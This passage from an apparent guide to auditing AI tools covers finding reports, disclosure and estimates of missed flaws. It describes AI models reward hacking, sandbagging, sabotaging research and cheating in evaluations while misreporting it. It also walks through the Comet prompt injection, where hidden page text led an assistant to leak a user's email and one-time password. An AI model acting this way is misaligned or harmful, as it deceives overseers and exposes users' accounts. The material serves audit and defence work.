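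Vendors may quote a null result as if it were an approval, and a long list of passed tests can make the failures hard to find. Putting these tests in a table at the back of the report, with the method and hours spent on each, limits both problems. Auditors should keep a similar list of the observations they dropped, with the reason for each. If an editor later encounters a crash that the auditors dropped because they couldn't reproduce it, the next auditor will know which file to try first.

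## Reporting the results and checking the fixes

Auditors write up each finding so that a programmer who took no part in the audit can fix the fault and someone can later check the fix. The report as a whole must also serve readers who won't fix anything, such as a buyer deciding whether to sign a contract.

### The fields of an entry

Crighton and colleagues use the same fields for all 12 findings on the object detector YOLOv7. One finding concerns zip bombs, small compressed files that expand to an enormous size when unpacked.

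| Field | Purpose | Entry for the zip bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Names the fault in one line | A function downloads and unzips files from any web address. |
| Identifier and type | Lets people refer to the finding and group it with others | TOB-YOLO-8, denial of service |
| Target | Shows where to look | Three scripts that train and test models |
| Severity and difficulty | Help readers decide what to repair first | Low severity, high difficulty |
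| Description | Explains the cause, with the relevant code | If a dataset is missing, the function fetches it from an address in a settings file and unzips it unchecked. |
| Scenario | Describes who could do what to whom | An attacker changes the address. A user starts training without reading the file, and a zip bomb halts the program. |
| Short-term remedy | Stops this attack | Check the file's size before unzipping it. |
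| Long-term remedy | Removes the cause | Limit the addresses, or verify each download. |

Writing the scenario is a good check on the severity grade. If the auditors can't describe a plausible victim, the grade is probably too high.

A remedy should be specific enough to test. YOLOv7 unsafely passes commands to the operating system in seven places, and the short-term remedy is to switch off one setting in each. A reviewer can search the code for any places where it is still on. For 17 similar commands, the advice is to "be vigilant when handling user-provided inputs" and to limit or sanitise those inputs, which is too vague for the maintainers to tell when they have done enough.

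### An entry for FakeFinder's face swaps

Brennen and Ashley explained the deepfake detector's reliance on face swaps in a few paragraphs, under the heading that FakeFinder is "actually" a face-swap detector. A formal entry would need a narrower title, because the auditors didn't know which other kinds of fake the detectors could catch. It could read as follows, with illustrative grades, scenario and remedies:

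| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | FakeFinder doesn't tell users that five of its six detectors learned what a fake is from face swaps. |
| Identifier and type | FF-01, gap between documentation and behaviour |
| Target | The documentation and results screen, as audited between July and September 2021. The detectors concerned are Selimsef, WM, NTech, Eighteen Years Old and The Medics. |
| Expectation | The developers call FakeFinder a deepfake detector, so users can expect it to cover the main kinds of deepfake or to name those it may miss. |
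| Severity | High for an analyst who screens found videos for an intelligence report. Low for a demonstration. |
| Difficulty | Undetermined. An analyst can misread a score without any attacker. A forger could exploit the gap by using another technique, but only if the detectors miss it, and the audit did not establish which techniques they miss. |
| Description | In the training data for these five detectors, "fake" meant that software had swapped a face. The detectors may therefore miss altered lips or fully generated scenes. The sixth detector, Boken, came from another competition and needs a separate check. |
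| Evidence | The competition organisers list four methods for making the training fakes, and all four swap faces. Neither the documentation nor the interface mentions this. |
| Scenario | Someone alters the lips and voice in a genuine speech. An analyst uploads it, sees six low scores and reports that the speech is authentic. |
| Short-term remedy | Print beside every result: "Five of the six detectors learned from face swaps. A low score does not rule out other fakes." |
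| Long-term remedy | Run all six detectors on 100 clips with altered lips and 100 fully generated clips. Publish the results, and retrain or replace any detector that misses too many. |
| Check of the repair | Show the new screen to ten analysts and ask what a low score means for a clip with altered lips. At least nine should answer that it settles nothing. |

The entry has three fields that Crighton and colleagues don't use. "Expectation" and "evidence" matter more for findings about behaviour than for findings about code, where the faulty lines often show the problem without further explanation. The last field is there because a developer could add the warning in an hour and users could still overlook it.

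### The whole report

A complete report needs these parts, roughly in this order:

1. A one-page summary with the main question, the answer, the worst findings and any use for which the tool is unsuitable.
2. The auditors' names and skills, who paid them, what they could see and how long they had.
3. The scope, including the exact version.
4. What the auditors examined in each component, how closely, and what they left out.
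5. The threat model.
6. A table of findings, followed by the full entries.
7. The tests that found nothing.
8. The developer's response and the state of each repair.
9. The changes that would make the results out of date.
10. Appendices with the definitions of the grades, the testing software and minor suggestions.

The YOLOv7 report contains most of these. Crighton and colleagues put their code-quality recommendations in an appendix, where they don't distract from the findings. They also list the gaps in coverage, explaining why each exists and what a longer review could do. But this list begins on page 11, and the summary doesn't repeat it. Many readers will stop at the summary, so it should name the largest gap.

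Standard wording can mislead too. The notices at the front of the YOLOv7 report mention a statement of work and information that a client may provide, although nobody commissioned the audit. Summaries can also differ from the findings. Trail of Bits opens its post about the audit with 11 vulnerabilities but later gives 12 security issues, and it counts three medium-severity findings where the report has two. These slips are harmless, but they leave readers unsure which document is right. Someone should check every number in a summary against the table of findings.

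The developer, the buyer and the end user need different things from the audit results. The developer needs the version, the input that triggers each fault and a way to check that the repair works. Buyers need to know whether the findings apply to their own use. The newsroom from the earlier examples can ignore a fault in live streaming if it never uses live streams, but before it starts uploading still images, it needs to know that nobody tested them. Buyers also need to know who paid for the audit and when the results expire.

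End users will probably never open the report. An editor on deadline, for example, needs one sentence on the results screen, such as "This detector flags about one in 13 genuine clips." Someone who appears in a wrongly flagged clip needs even less of the report, but needs an address to complain to.

### What reports leave out

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a checklist of the background that readers need to interpret a result. An audit card can be a separate page or part of the main report. It covers six features:

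- who the auditors are;
- what they evaluated, and when the result expires;
- how they evaluated it;
- their access, time and other resources;
- the integrity of the process, including how someone chose and paid the auditors;
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can send corrections.

For all of these, auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues used the card to score 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models from 2023 to 2025. A report got 2 points for full information on an item, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none. They judged only the reporting, so a report that explained why nobody had reviewed it could still get full marks for that item.

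| Item | Average score |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators examined | 1.25 |
| How they examined it | 1.15 |
| Justifications | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity of the process | 0.15 |

Of the 20 reports, only seven gave any information about access and resources, and three about integrity. Those three mostly described contracts with test participants, not with the evaluators. None of the 20 stated what would make its results obsolete.

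In 13 of the 20 reports, developers wrote about their own models, so the averages don't represent independent audits well. But the other seven, by Apollo Research, METR and government AI safety institutes, all scored zero for integrity. Readers of these seven reports had no means of judging the evaluators' independence, which is the main advantage of an outside evaluator.

Guidance is part of the problem, since only eight of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined call for disclosure about integrity, and only two call for disclosure about access. Filling in an audit card also takes time, which small teams lack, and nobody checks whether its contents are true. Still, the most neglected items take little effort to supply. For example, Brennen and Ashley needed two sentences to tell readers that FakeFinder's developers were their colleagues and that this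 was their first AI audit.

### The Jupyter flaw

A report on an unrepaired security fault can also serve as instructions for an attacker. In coordinated disclosure, the auditors therefore tell the developer first and publish after an agreed time for repair. IQT Labs had to do this during its audit of the language model RoBERTa, for a flaw in Jupyter Notebook, the program it had chosen as RoBERTa's surroundings. IQT Labs describes what happened:

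1. Discovery. On 25 April 2022, Ryan Ashley tried to re-enact a known attack on an old version of Jupyter. He could read sensitive files but not change them. He then noticed that he could change them if he added an authorisation token, a random password that the program generates. Jupyter kept this token as plain text in a hidden folder. It left hidden files out of its lists, but handed one over to anyone who asked for it by name.
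2. Proof. Within about three days, Ashley had stolen the token in a test environment and used it to pose as a legitimate user. He spent another week confirming the flaw and preparing a demonstration.
3. Contact. He wrote to the address that Jupyter's developers keep for security reports. They confirmed the flaw and found that a related program, Jupyter Server, shared it.
4. Public identifier. GitHub, which hosts the code, confirmed the flaw independently and assigned CVE numbers.
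5. Repair. Jupyter checked whether a folder was hidden before listing it, but made no such check on the files inside. Ashley wrote a patch that added the missing checks, and the developers commented on it. The repair was ready seven weeks after the discovery.

IQT Labs' rules also require waiting 60 to 90 days before disclosing a flaw publicly, so that developers can finish and release a patch. The new version was available after seven weeks, which gave users at least 11 days to install it before IQT Labs described the flaw publicly. Writing the patch was optional, and many people who find flaws leave the repair to the developer.

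Ashley later realised that he had been running the original attack incorrectly. Had he run it correctly, it would have overwritten the file as he expected, and he would never have noticed the flaw. Auditors can plan ahead for how to handle such chance discoveries. Jupyter's developers had no part in the RoBERTa audit. A contract with a vendor should therefore set terms for publishing the audit and also let auditors report flaws in other people's software directly to its maintainers.

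### When the developer doesn't answer

Trail of Bits followed similar steps with YOLOv7 and got no reply. It told the maintainers about the planned review on 24 May 2023 and wrote again when the work began. On 10 July it told them it had found security problems, and on 26 July it announced that it would publish on 21 August. The faults were still there when it published its post on 15 November, 128 days after the first message about findings. It filed the issues with the project the same day.

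Publishing was reasonable by then, because users could protect themselves and nobody seemed to be working on a fix. Trail of Bits advised companies that already used YOLOv7 to stop accepting datasets, model files and settings from their own users until the code changed. It also proposed a replacement for the function that runs text from settings files as code. However, the full report includes an example of a malicious settings file. Auditors in this position could publish the warning first and hold back working examples for a few more weeks.

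A long delay before publication is harder to justify for many behavioural flaws. If a detector wrongly flags clips of dark-skinned people more often, publishing the gap helps attackers little, and each week of delay prolongs the harm. The vendor needs time to check the figures, but two weeks may be enough. FakeFinder's face-swap limit is an intermediate case, because forgers who read about it could switch to another technique.

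### Flaws in a model that others have built on

Jupyter's users could install the fix with one update. A flaw in a widely used model is harder to fix because the developer no longer controls all the copies. Trail of Bits reports that YOLOv7 has more than 3,000 forks, which are copies of the code that other people can change. Even if the maintainers had fixed the original, each fork's owner would have had to copy the fix.

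Corrections to a model's weights are hard to pass on to the companies that use it. A company that has trained RoBERTa further on its own documents would have to repeat that training and its tests to use new weights from the developer, and its customers may not know that the product contains RoBERTa. Separate models can also share a flaw. A prompt that gets past one chatbot's safeguards may work on several competitors' chatbots, so telling only one developer leaves the others exposed.

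In 2025, Shayne Longpre of MIT and co-authors from Stanford and other institutions proposed a framework for outsiders to disclose AI flaws and for developers to report what they had done about them. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, Longpre thinks the infrastructure for repairing these flaws lags far behind that of cybersecurity.

Longpre and colleagues' 2026 survey supports this. Researchers who had found a flaw in several developers' models asked them where to report it, and were often told to fill in several different forms. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Eight of the 12 reporting systems coordinate with other organisations in some way, but the survey found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

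Their FLARE-AI form lets people write a report once and send it to many recipients:

1. The reporter answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In the last case the form points to the proper authorities and goes no further, because even holding the evidence may be a crime.
2. The answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can have up to 30.
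3. The software produces a report that other programs can read, and suggests recipients based on the models it names.
4. The reporter chooses who gets it, or downloads it and sends it to nobody. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, and several of those organisations have agreed to receive reports in this way. Nobody has yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. Sending reports of an unrepaired flaw to more people makes a leak more likely. Longpre and colleagues also leave for future work the flaws that spread when people train a model further or build on shared training data.

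For now, the auditors of such a model have to do part of this work themselves. They can tell the developer, the site that hosts the weights and the largest known users, then publish a test that smaller users can run. To test a product that uses RoBERTa, a user could add the troublesome punctuation to ten names and count how many the product still finds.

### Comet's dates

The case of the AI browser Comet shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a developer has fixed a flaw. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, is the source for most of the dates below. Both work for Brave, a browser company that was developing a similar assistant and so had a commercial interest in the subject.

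| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Before the launch, Trail of Bits uses hostile web pages to make Comet's assistant send out a user's emails. |
| 25 July 2025 | After the launch, Brave finds a related weakness and reports it to Perplexity, Comet's developer. |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledges the report and makes a first repair. |
| 28 July | Brave tests again and finds the repair incomplete. |
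| 11 August | Brave tells Perplexity that it will publish in a week. |
| 13 August | Brave's last test suggests that the repair works. |
| 20 August | Brave publishes. It later adds that further tests showed the repair was still incomplete, and that it has reported the problem again. |
| February 2026 | Trail of Bits publishes its account of the April audit. |

Brave's attack began with a Reddit comment that hid instructions behind a spoiler tag. When a user asked for a summary of the page, the assistant looked up the user's email address, requested a one-time password from Perplexity, read it in the user's Gmail and posted the address and password in a reply to the comment. The attacker could then take over the user's Perplexity account. Trail of Bits had used its own pages, but Brave needed only a comment on someone else's site. In both cases, the assistant treated text on a page as if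 the user had written it.

Perplexity says it closed the gaps before launch, but Trail of Bits refers readers to the company for details of the repairs and doesn't report a retest. Brave's results show that this type of attack worked on the released browser, but Brave ran different attacks, so we don't know whether any of the April ones still worked. Perplexity may have blocked the reported attacks without removing their common cause, or a later change may have reopened a gap. The published facts don't show which happened, or how safe Comet was in February 2026.

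The ten months between the audit and its publication also matter to buyers, because someone choosing a browser in autumn 2025 could read Brave's account but not the one by the auditors Perplexity had hired.

### Checking a repair

In a fix review, the auditors check whether a reported fault has gone. It takes five steps:

1. Reproduce the fault in the old version. If the test no longer works there, a pass in the new version means nothing.
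2. Repeat the test on the repaired version, as customers receive it.
3. Try variations, and other routes to the same fault.
4. Check that the repair hasn't caused a new problem.
5. Record the version, the date and the result: repaired, partly repaired, not repaired or not checked.

The third step takes the most skill. A reviewer who had tested only Jupyter Notebook would have missed the same flaw in Jupyter Server. With a language model, a fix may block one wording of an attack but not another. Even Brave's second retest gave a misleadingly good result.

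The fourth step matters most for behavioural flaws. Suppose the newsroom's vendor responds to the finding on false alarms with release 4.3. On 400 new genuine clips, it flags 11, or 2.75%, with a confidence interval of about 1.1% to 4.4%. The whole interval is below the newsroom's limit of 5%, so the auditors could call the fault repaired. But on 400 new fakes, it misses 76, or 19%, where release 4.2 missed 9%. The interval runs from about 15.2% to 22.8%, above the limit of 15%. The vendor has probably just made the detector less likely to flag any clip. The auditors close the finding on false alarms and open a new one on missed fakes.

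Auditors need new clips to check the fix in release 4.3 because the vendor may have trained that release on the old ones. Repairs usually arrive after an audit has ended, so the contract should set aside a few days to review them. If it doesn't, the report should state that the vendor claims to have repaired the fault and that the auditors haven't checked.

### When a result expires

A fix review covers only the reported faults, while an update can change much else. Staufer and colleagues suggest that auditors state in advance what would make a result obsolete, such as substantial further training, a change in a component or a new setting for the tool. For the newsroom's detector, the list could look like this:

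| Change | Results that expire | Results that probably still hold |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor retrains the model. | Error rates, including gaps between groups | Whether strangers can open stored clips |
| The upload page compresses clips more. | Error rates | Whether editors understand the scores |
| The vendor moves its storage. | Who can open clips, and whether the vendor deletes them | Error rates |
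| The vendor redesigns the results screen. | Whether editors understand the scores | Error rates and storage tests |
| Forgers adopt a new video generator. | The rate of missed fakes | The false positive rate on genuine clips |

The last change happens without any update, so a report should also give an expiry date. For findings about missed fakes, a year would be generous. The contract should oblige the vendor to disclose the other changes, because it may not announce them or may describe retraining as a minor improvement.

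### Retests after a public audit

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) is the best-known study of what happens after a public audit. It follows up Gender Shades, an audit of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Gender Shades had found that products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on other people. All three companies released updates within seven months. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini tested the products again with the same photographs of parliamentarians, along with products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named.

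| Product | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate in the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The overall error rates of the three named companies fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Kairos and Amazon had overall error rates of 6.6% and 8.7%, well above those of the other three.

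The comparison suggests that publicity leads companies to improve, but it isn't an experiment. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos earlier, so they may have been improving too. IBM, which had been named, still did almost as badly as Kairos. The named companies also knew which benchmark they had done badly on, so they could have tuned their systems to it.

*Saving Face* (2020) found that companies that had already faced a public audit again had smaller gaps between groups on a different set of photographs, so they had probably done more than memorise the first set. By then Amazon had also been publicly audited and had updated its product. But both Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps in guessing gender, the task that auditors had publicised. Companies may therefore fix what an audit measures and leave similar faults elsewhere. An auditor who returns for a retest should add at least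 one task that the first report didn't mention.

Publicity can only have an effect if audit results are published, and New York City has tried to ensure this by law. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and post the results. In 2024, Wright and co-authors reported that student investigators had checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, fewer than 5%.

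The other 373 may not all have broken the law. Employers have considerable freedom to decide whether their software counts as a hiring tool under the law, so outsiders can't tell whether a company that posted no audit was required to post one. Nearly all the published audits showed adverse impact ratios above 0.8, the usual threshold for concern. Either the tools were mostly fair by this measure, or employers with worse results decided not to post them. A buyer who receives one favourable audit from a vendor should ask how many others the vendor has commissioned.

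## How much audits miss

A favourable audit can be honest but wrong, because the auditors may have overlooked faults. Readers can't tell from the report, which lists only the faults the auditors found. People will eventually notice some of the others while using the tool.

Researchers estimate how much audits miss by planting flaws. One group puts a flaw in a tool, and another group audits the tool without knowing what the flaw is. The share of planted flaws that the auditors find is an estimate of the share of similar real flaws they would find. Including a few tools with no planted flaw shows how often the auditors raise false alarms.

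### A language model with a hidden objective

The best-known test of this kind is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks and co-authors published in 2025. They gave a language model the objective of reward hacking, or earning high scores in training without doing what the scores are meant to encourage, and trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that looked for the objective found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

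Access probably explains much of the difference, since the team that failed could use the model only through an interface. The study also introduced a technique, available through some interfaces, in which auditors make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. That message may reveal information the model has learned to withhold as an assistant.

Three of the four teams found the flaw, a detection rate of 75%, but with so few teams the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. All four examined the same model, so the result is evidence about only one flaw. The teams also had no harmless model to examine, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms. The same people can't repeat the experiment because they now know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that auditors vary in skill, and that recruiting enough experts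 for meaningful statistics is almost impossible.

### Tests that include harmless models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a harder test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one could. The auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging. The other three were harmless, though two had odd habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning.

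After 160 person-hours, the auditors had judged only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. They wrote that they were confident the sandbagger they missed was the only model that should be deployed.

The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it also improved some of the harmless models, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. The auditors corrected two of their judgements and abandoned the one they had got right, for a final score of two out of five. They ran out of time before trying this training method on every model and task. Later analysis suggested it would probably have corrected two more of their judgements.

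Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and a handful of models are too few to establish a detection rate. Their test was also difficult because the people who planted the flaws were trying to defeat the auditors.

Auditors did much better when nobody had tried to hide the flaws. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data. An AI system tested these and two harmless versions in about 2,100 conversations, and a human auditor reviewed the results. He classified all five correctly within two hours. Random guessing would do this one time in 32.

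The AI system's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but these got lost among thousands of others, many showing milder misbehaviour. The human auditor found them by reading the conversations with the worst scores. This is worth doing with any automated auditor, because an average can hide a rare but serious fault. The result is less reassuring about Anthropic's audits in general, since the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing and the auditor worked for the company.

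### AI systems as auditors

An AI auditor can repeat the same test many times without remembering the answer, so researchers can measure its detection rate more precisely than a human team's. Four projects have done this with different kinds of planted flaw:

- Anthropic gave an AI auditor the model from the experiment by Marks and co-authors.
- Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in 56 models.
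- Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, studied fine-tuning, in which customers train a provider's model further on their own data. Eight of their models had harmful training and five had harmless training.
- Redwood Research's *Research sabotage in ML codebases* used nine collections of machine-learning code, with sabotaged variants.

| Test | Flaws found | False alarms |
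|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13% of single runs, and 42% when the system pooled many runs | The model always had a hidden objective |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat, and 58.0% with the best extra tool | Each run allowed ten guesses, of which only one had to be right |
| Egler and colleagues | 56.2% of audits of harmful models | 1% of audits of harmless models |
| Redwood Research | AUROC of 0.77, with the right fix as first choice in 42% of cases | Included in the AUROC |

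Only Egler and colleagues report both a detection rate and a false alarm rate, but their detection rate can depend on a single false alarm. They ran 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false alarm rate means one false alarm. If no false alarms were allowed, the same set of tools would catch only 6.2% of the harmful models. Another set caught 45.3% without any false alarms. The 100 audits also covered only five harmless models, too few to predict how often the auditor would wrongly accuse an ordinary customer.

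When flaws are rare, even a 1% false alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. If one customer in 100 trains a harmful model, only about 36% of the alarms from an auditor with these rates would be correct.

Extra tools didn't always help. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditor a summary of conversations in which another AI system had tested the model, the auditor's success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. The auditor spent its time following up the summary's suggestions and explored less on its own. Anthropic's auditor also tended to fixate on an early idea, which is why pooling many runs helped.

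The best tools automatically generated a wide variety of prompts. In one case, the planted behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treat everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this. But when a tool repeatedly made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. This led the auditor to compare how the model treated people from different companies and identify the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

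Humans aren't clearly better than AI models at this work. In Redwood Research's test, people using language models did slightly worse than the best AI auditor, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

Results from planted flaws apply to real audits only if the planted flaws are about as hard to find as real ones. That difficulty can depend heavily on how researchers plant the flaw. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, the average success rate was 51.3% for models trained with the easiest method and 22.2% for those trained with the hardest. Nobody knows which of these is closer in difficulty to a flaw that arises by accident.

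A planted flaw may also fail to appear in a model's behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on a smaller language model than the one in the main tests. Only seven passed, meaning they showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it and far more often than the unaltered model did. Researchers should therefore confirm that each flaw is present before they count it as missed, because auditors aren't at fault for missing a behaviour that barely exists.

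A test of auditors can also mislead when a supposedly clean model has a real flaw. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, spent several years testing methods for finding planted backdoors. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report that models often develop similar weaknesses without anyone planting them, for instance by learning to associate cows with grass. If an auditor flags such a model, the test may record a false alarm even though the auditor has found something useful. The programme also found that methods that work on image models often fail on language models. A buyer should therefore ask an audit firm for its results on the same kind of tool.

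### Estimating missed flaws from two separate teams

Planting realistic flaws is too much work for most audits. A simpler way to estimate how many flaws an audit missed is to have two teams audit the same tool separately and compare the flaws they find. This method is called capture-recapture, after the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish they catch and counting how many marked ones are in a second catch.

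Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team has found 6 of the first team's 12 flaws, or half. If it also found half of all the flaws in the tool, its 10 flaws suggest a total of 20. In general,

estimated total = A × B / C,

where A and B are the two teams' counts and C is the number in common. *Defect Management Strategies in Software Development* (2012) describes an estimate from these same three counts for software reviews. The teams have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about four remain.

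The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the overlap. It would be 24 with five flaws in common and about 17 with seven. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014), suitable estimates need at least four inspectors. Few audits have that many people who can work separately.

The calculation also assumes that:

- the teams examine the same version and scope, and nobody repairs anything in between;
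- they don't share notes or follow the same checklist;
- someone can tell when two reports describe the same flaw;
- every reported flaw is real;
- within each team's search, all flaws are equally easy to find.

The last assumption is almost always false. Suppose a tool has 10 easy flaws, which each team has a 90% chance of finding, and 30 hard ones, which each team has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each team finds 9 easy flaws and 3 hard ones, or 12 in all. They have about 8.4 in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives 12 × 12 / 8.4, or about 17 flaws. The teams have found about 16 between them, so they would conclude that only one or two remain. In fact, about 24 remain, nearly all of them hard to find.

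Some versions of the method are meant to correct for this. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts them by whether they allow for differences in how hard flaws are to find and in how skilled testers are. The three it describes as the most studied and effective each allow for only one of these differences.

The estimate can also be too high. This will happen if one team looks mainly at code and the other at error rates, because they will have few findings in common. A single false positive on one team's list also raises the estimate. AI auditors make it easy to do separate runs, but runs of the same model probably miss the same problems, which would make the estimate too low. A newsroom that pays for two audits of its detector should compare their security findings separately from their behavioural ones, and be suspicious of a low estimate of what remains.

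### Who should be on the team

Brennen argues that auditors with similar backgrounds miss similar things. Organisations often give audits to data scientists, many of whom view machine learning favourably. A team with similar backgrounds may also value agreement over raising a legitimate concern. IQT Labs therefore included lawyers and user interface designers in its teams.

Her best example comes from an audit of SkyScan, a tool that photographs aircraft and labels the pictures automatically. Two team members devised attacks that combined hardware and software, such as faking the GPS signal. They could do this only because one of them knew a lot about hardware.

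Brennen also recommends an adversarial mindset. Her teams began each audit by assuming that the tool was full of vulnerabilities and could cause real harm, which encouraged them to look in unlikely places.

This advice comes from experience with three audits. IQT Labs didn't give the same tool to a mixed team and a uniform one and count what each found. The SkyScan example makes the case for mixed skills plausible, but the mindset can cause false alarms, which planted-flaw tests can reveal. In the sandbagging test, the auditors were suspicious of all three harmless models. A team that expects every tool to be faulty needs strict standards of evidence, or a member whose job is to argue that an oddity is harmless.

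### Models that cheat in tests

The provider of a deepfake detector might interfere with an audit, but the detector itself can't try to pass it. A tool built on a language model may behave in ways that make its test results misleading, even if the provider is honest.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) describes cybersecurity tasks in which models had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated system, under rules that limited what they could do. AISI defines cheating as breaking those rules or going outside the task's scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. The term does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

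Every model AISI tested for this behaviour tried to cheat some of the time. Some searched the Internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target or probed the testing software for answers. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists five models and reports a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more, and AISI suspects that training details matter.

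AISI used another language model to read the records of each run and count the attempts. It calls these counts lower bounds because the monitoring model may have missed some cases. AISI's staff also check records by hand before publishing any capability results. To the best of their knowledge, no cheating has inflated these results, but they can't rule out undetected cheating.

Other ways of detecting cheating worked badly. When AISI asked the models about their conduct, the models didn't consistently admit to the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

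An assistant like Comet may complete a task without being able to do it as intended, so auditors have to check how it got the result. They should rely on browser and server logs instead of the assistant's own account, and test for shortcuts directly. For example, they could ask the assistant to find a phone number that appears only on a page it has been told not to open, then check whether the server received a request for that page. If it did, the shortcut is itself a finding, because users also set limits that they expect the assistant to respect.

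AISI's results concern rule-breaking during tests and don't show that the same models behave differently when nobody is testing them. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" where they believe nobody is watching. An assistant that recognises a test could behave well in the audit and badly afterwards. It could also do the reverse, as with the Claude models that took harmful actions after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

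Auditors can make tests harder for models to recognise. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an AI auditor the instructions, tool descriptions and code from real deployments. The auditor's score for how well its tests passed as real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which the models exploited shortcuts didn't change significantly, so in this case the less realistic tests hadn't missed much. But the new tests could still often be told apart from real use, and a model might react to the remaining clues. Auditors of a browser assistant should therefore base their tasks on real user requests, with personal details removed, and compare the test logs with a sample of logs from ordinary use.

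### Do incomplete audits give false comfort?

In the sandbagging test, auditors spent 160 hours and then confidently recommended a model that was hiding its abilities. Commercial audits may have less time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research also told NPR that it was very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings tested.

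But small audits do find serious faults, and those findings hold whatever else the auditors missed. One engineer found the hole in FakeFinder that let outsiders overwrite its files and, in another test, the flaw in Jupyter. Mallen himself thinks evaluations have produced fairly strong evidence that current AI systems don't game their tasks in pursuit of any very long-term goal. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who also chairs an industry group of evaluators, considers evaluation results among the industry's best evidence on safety, though evaluation is his own field.

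How much a buyer should trust a clean report depends on how often auditors find a serious fault when there is one. Suppose 20 of every 100 similar tools have a serious fault, and auditors find it in 12 of them without raising false alarms. The other 88 tools get a clean report, and 8 of these, or about 9%, are faulty, so the audit has cut the buyer's risk by more than half. If the auditors find the fault in only 2 of the 20, then 18 of the 98 tools with clean reports are faulty, or about 18%, which is barely lower than the 20% risk without an audit.

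The objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt clean reports from auditors whose detection rate is low or unknown, but a weak one for rejecting audits as a way to find faults. A clean report can do harm if it leads people to drop other precautions. If the newsroom stopped double-checking flagged clips after a favourable audit, an error that an editor would have caught could reach the front page.
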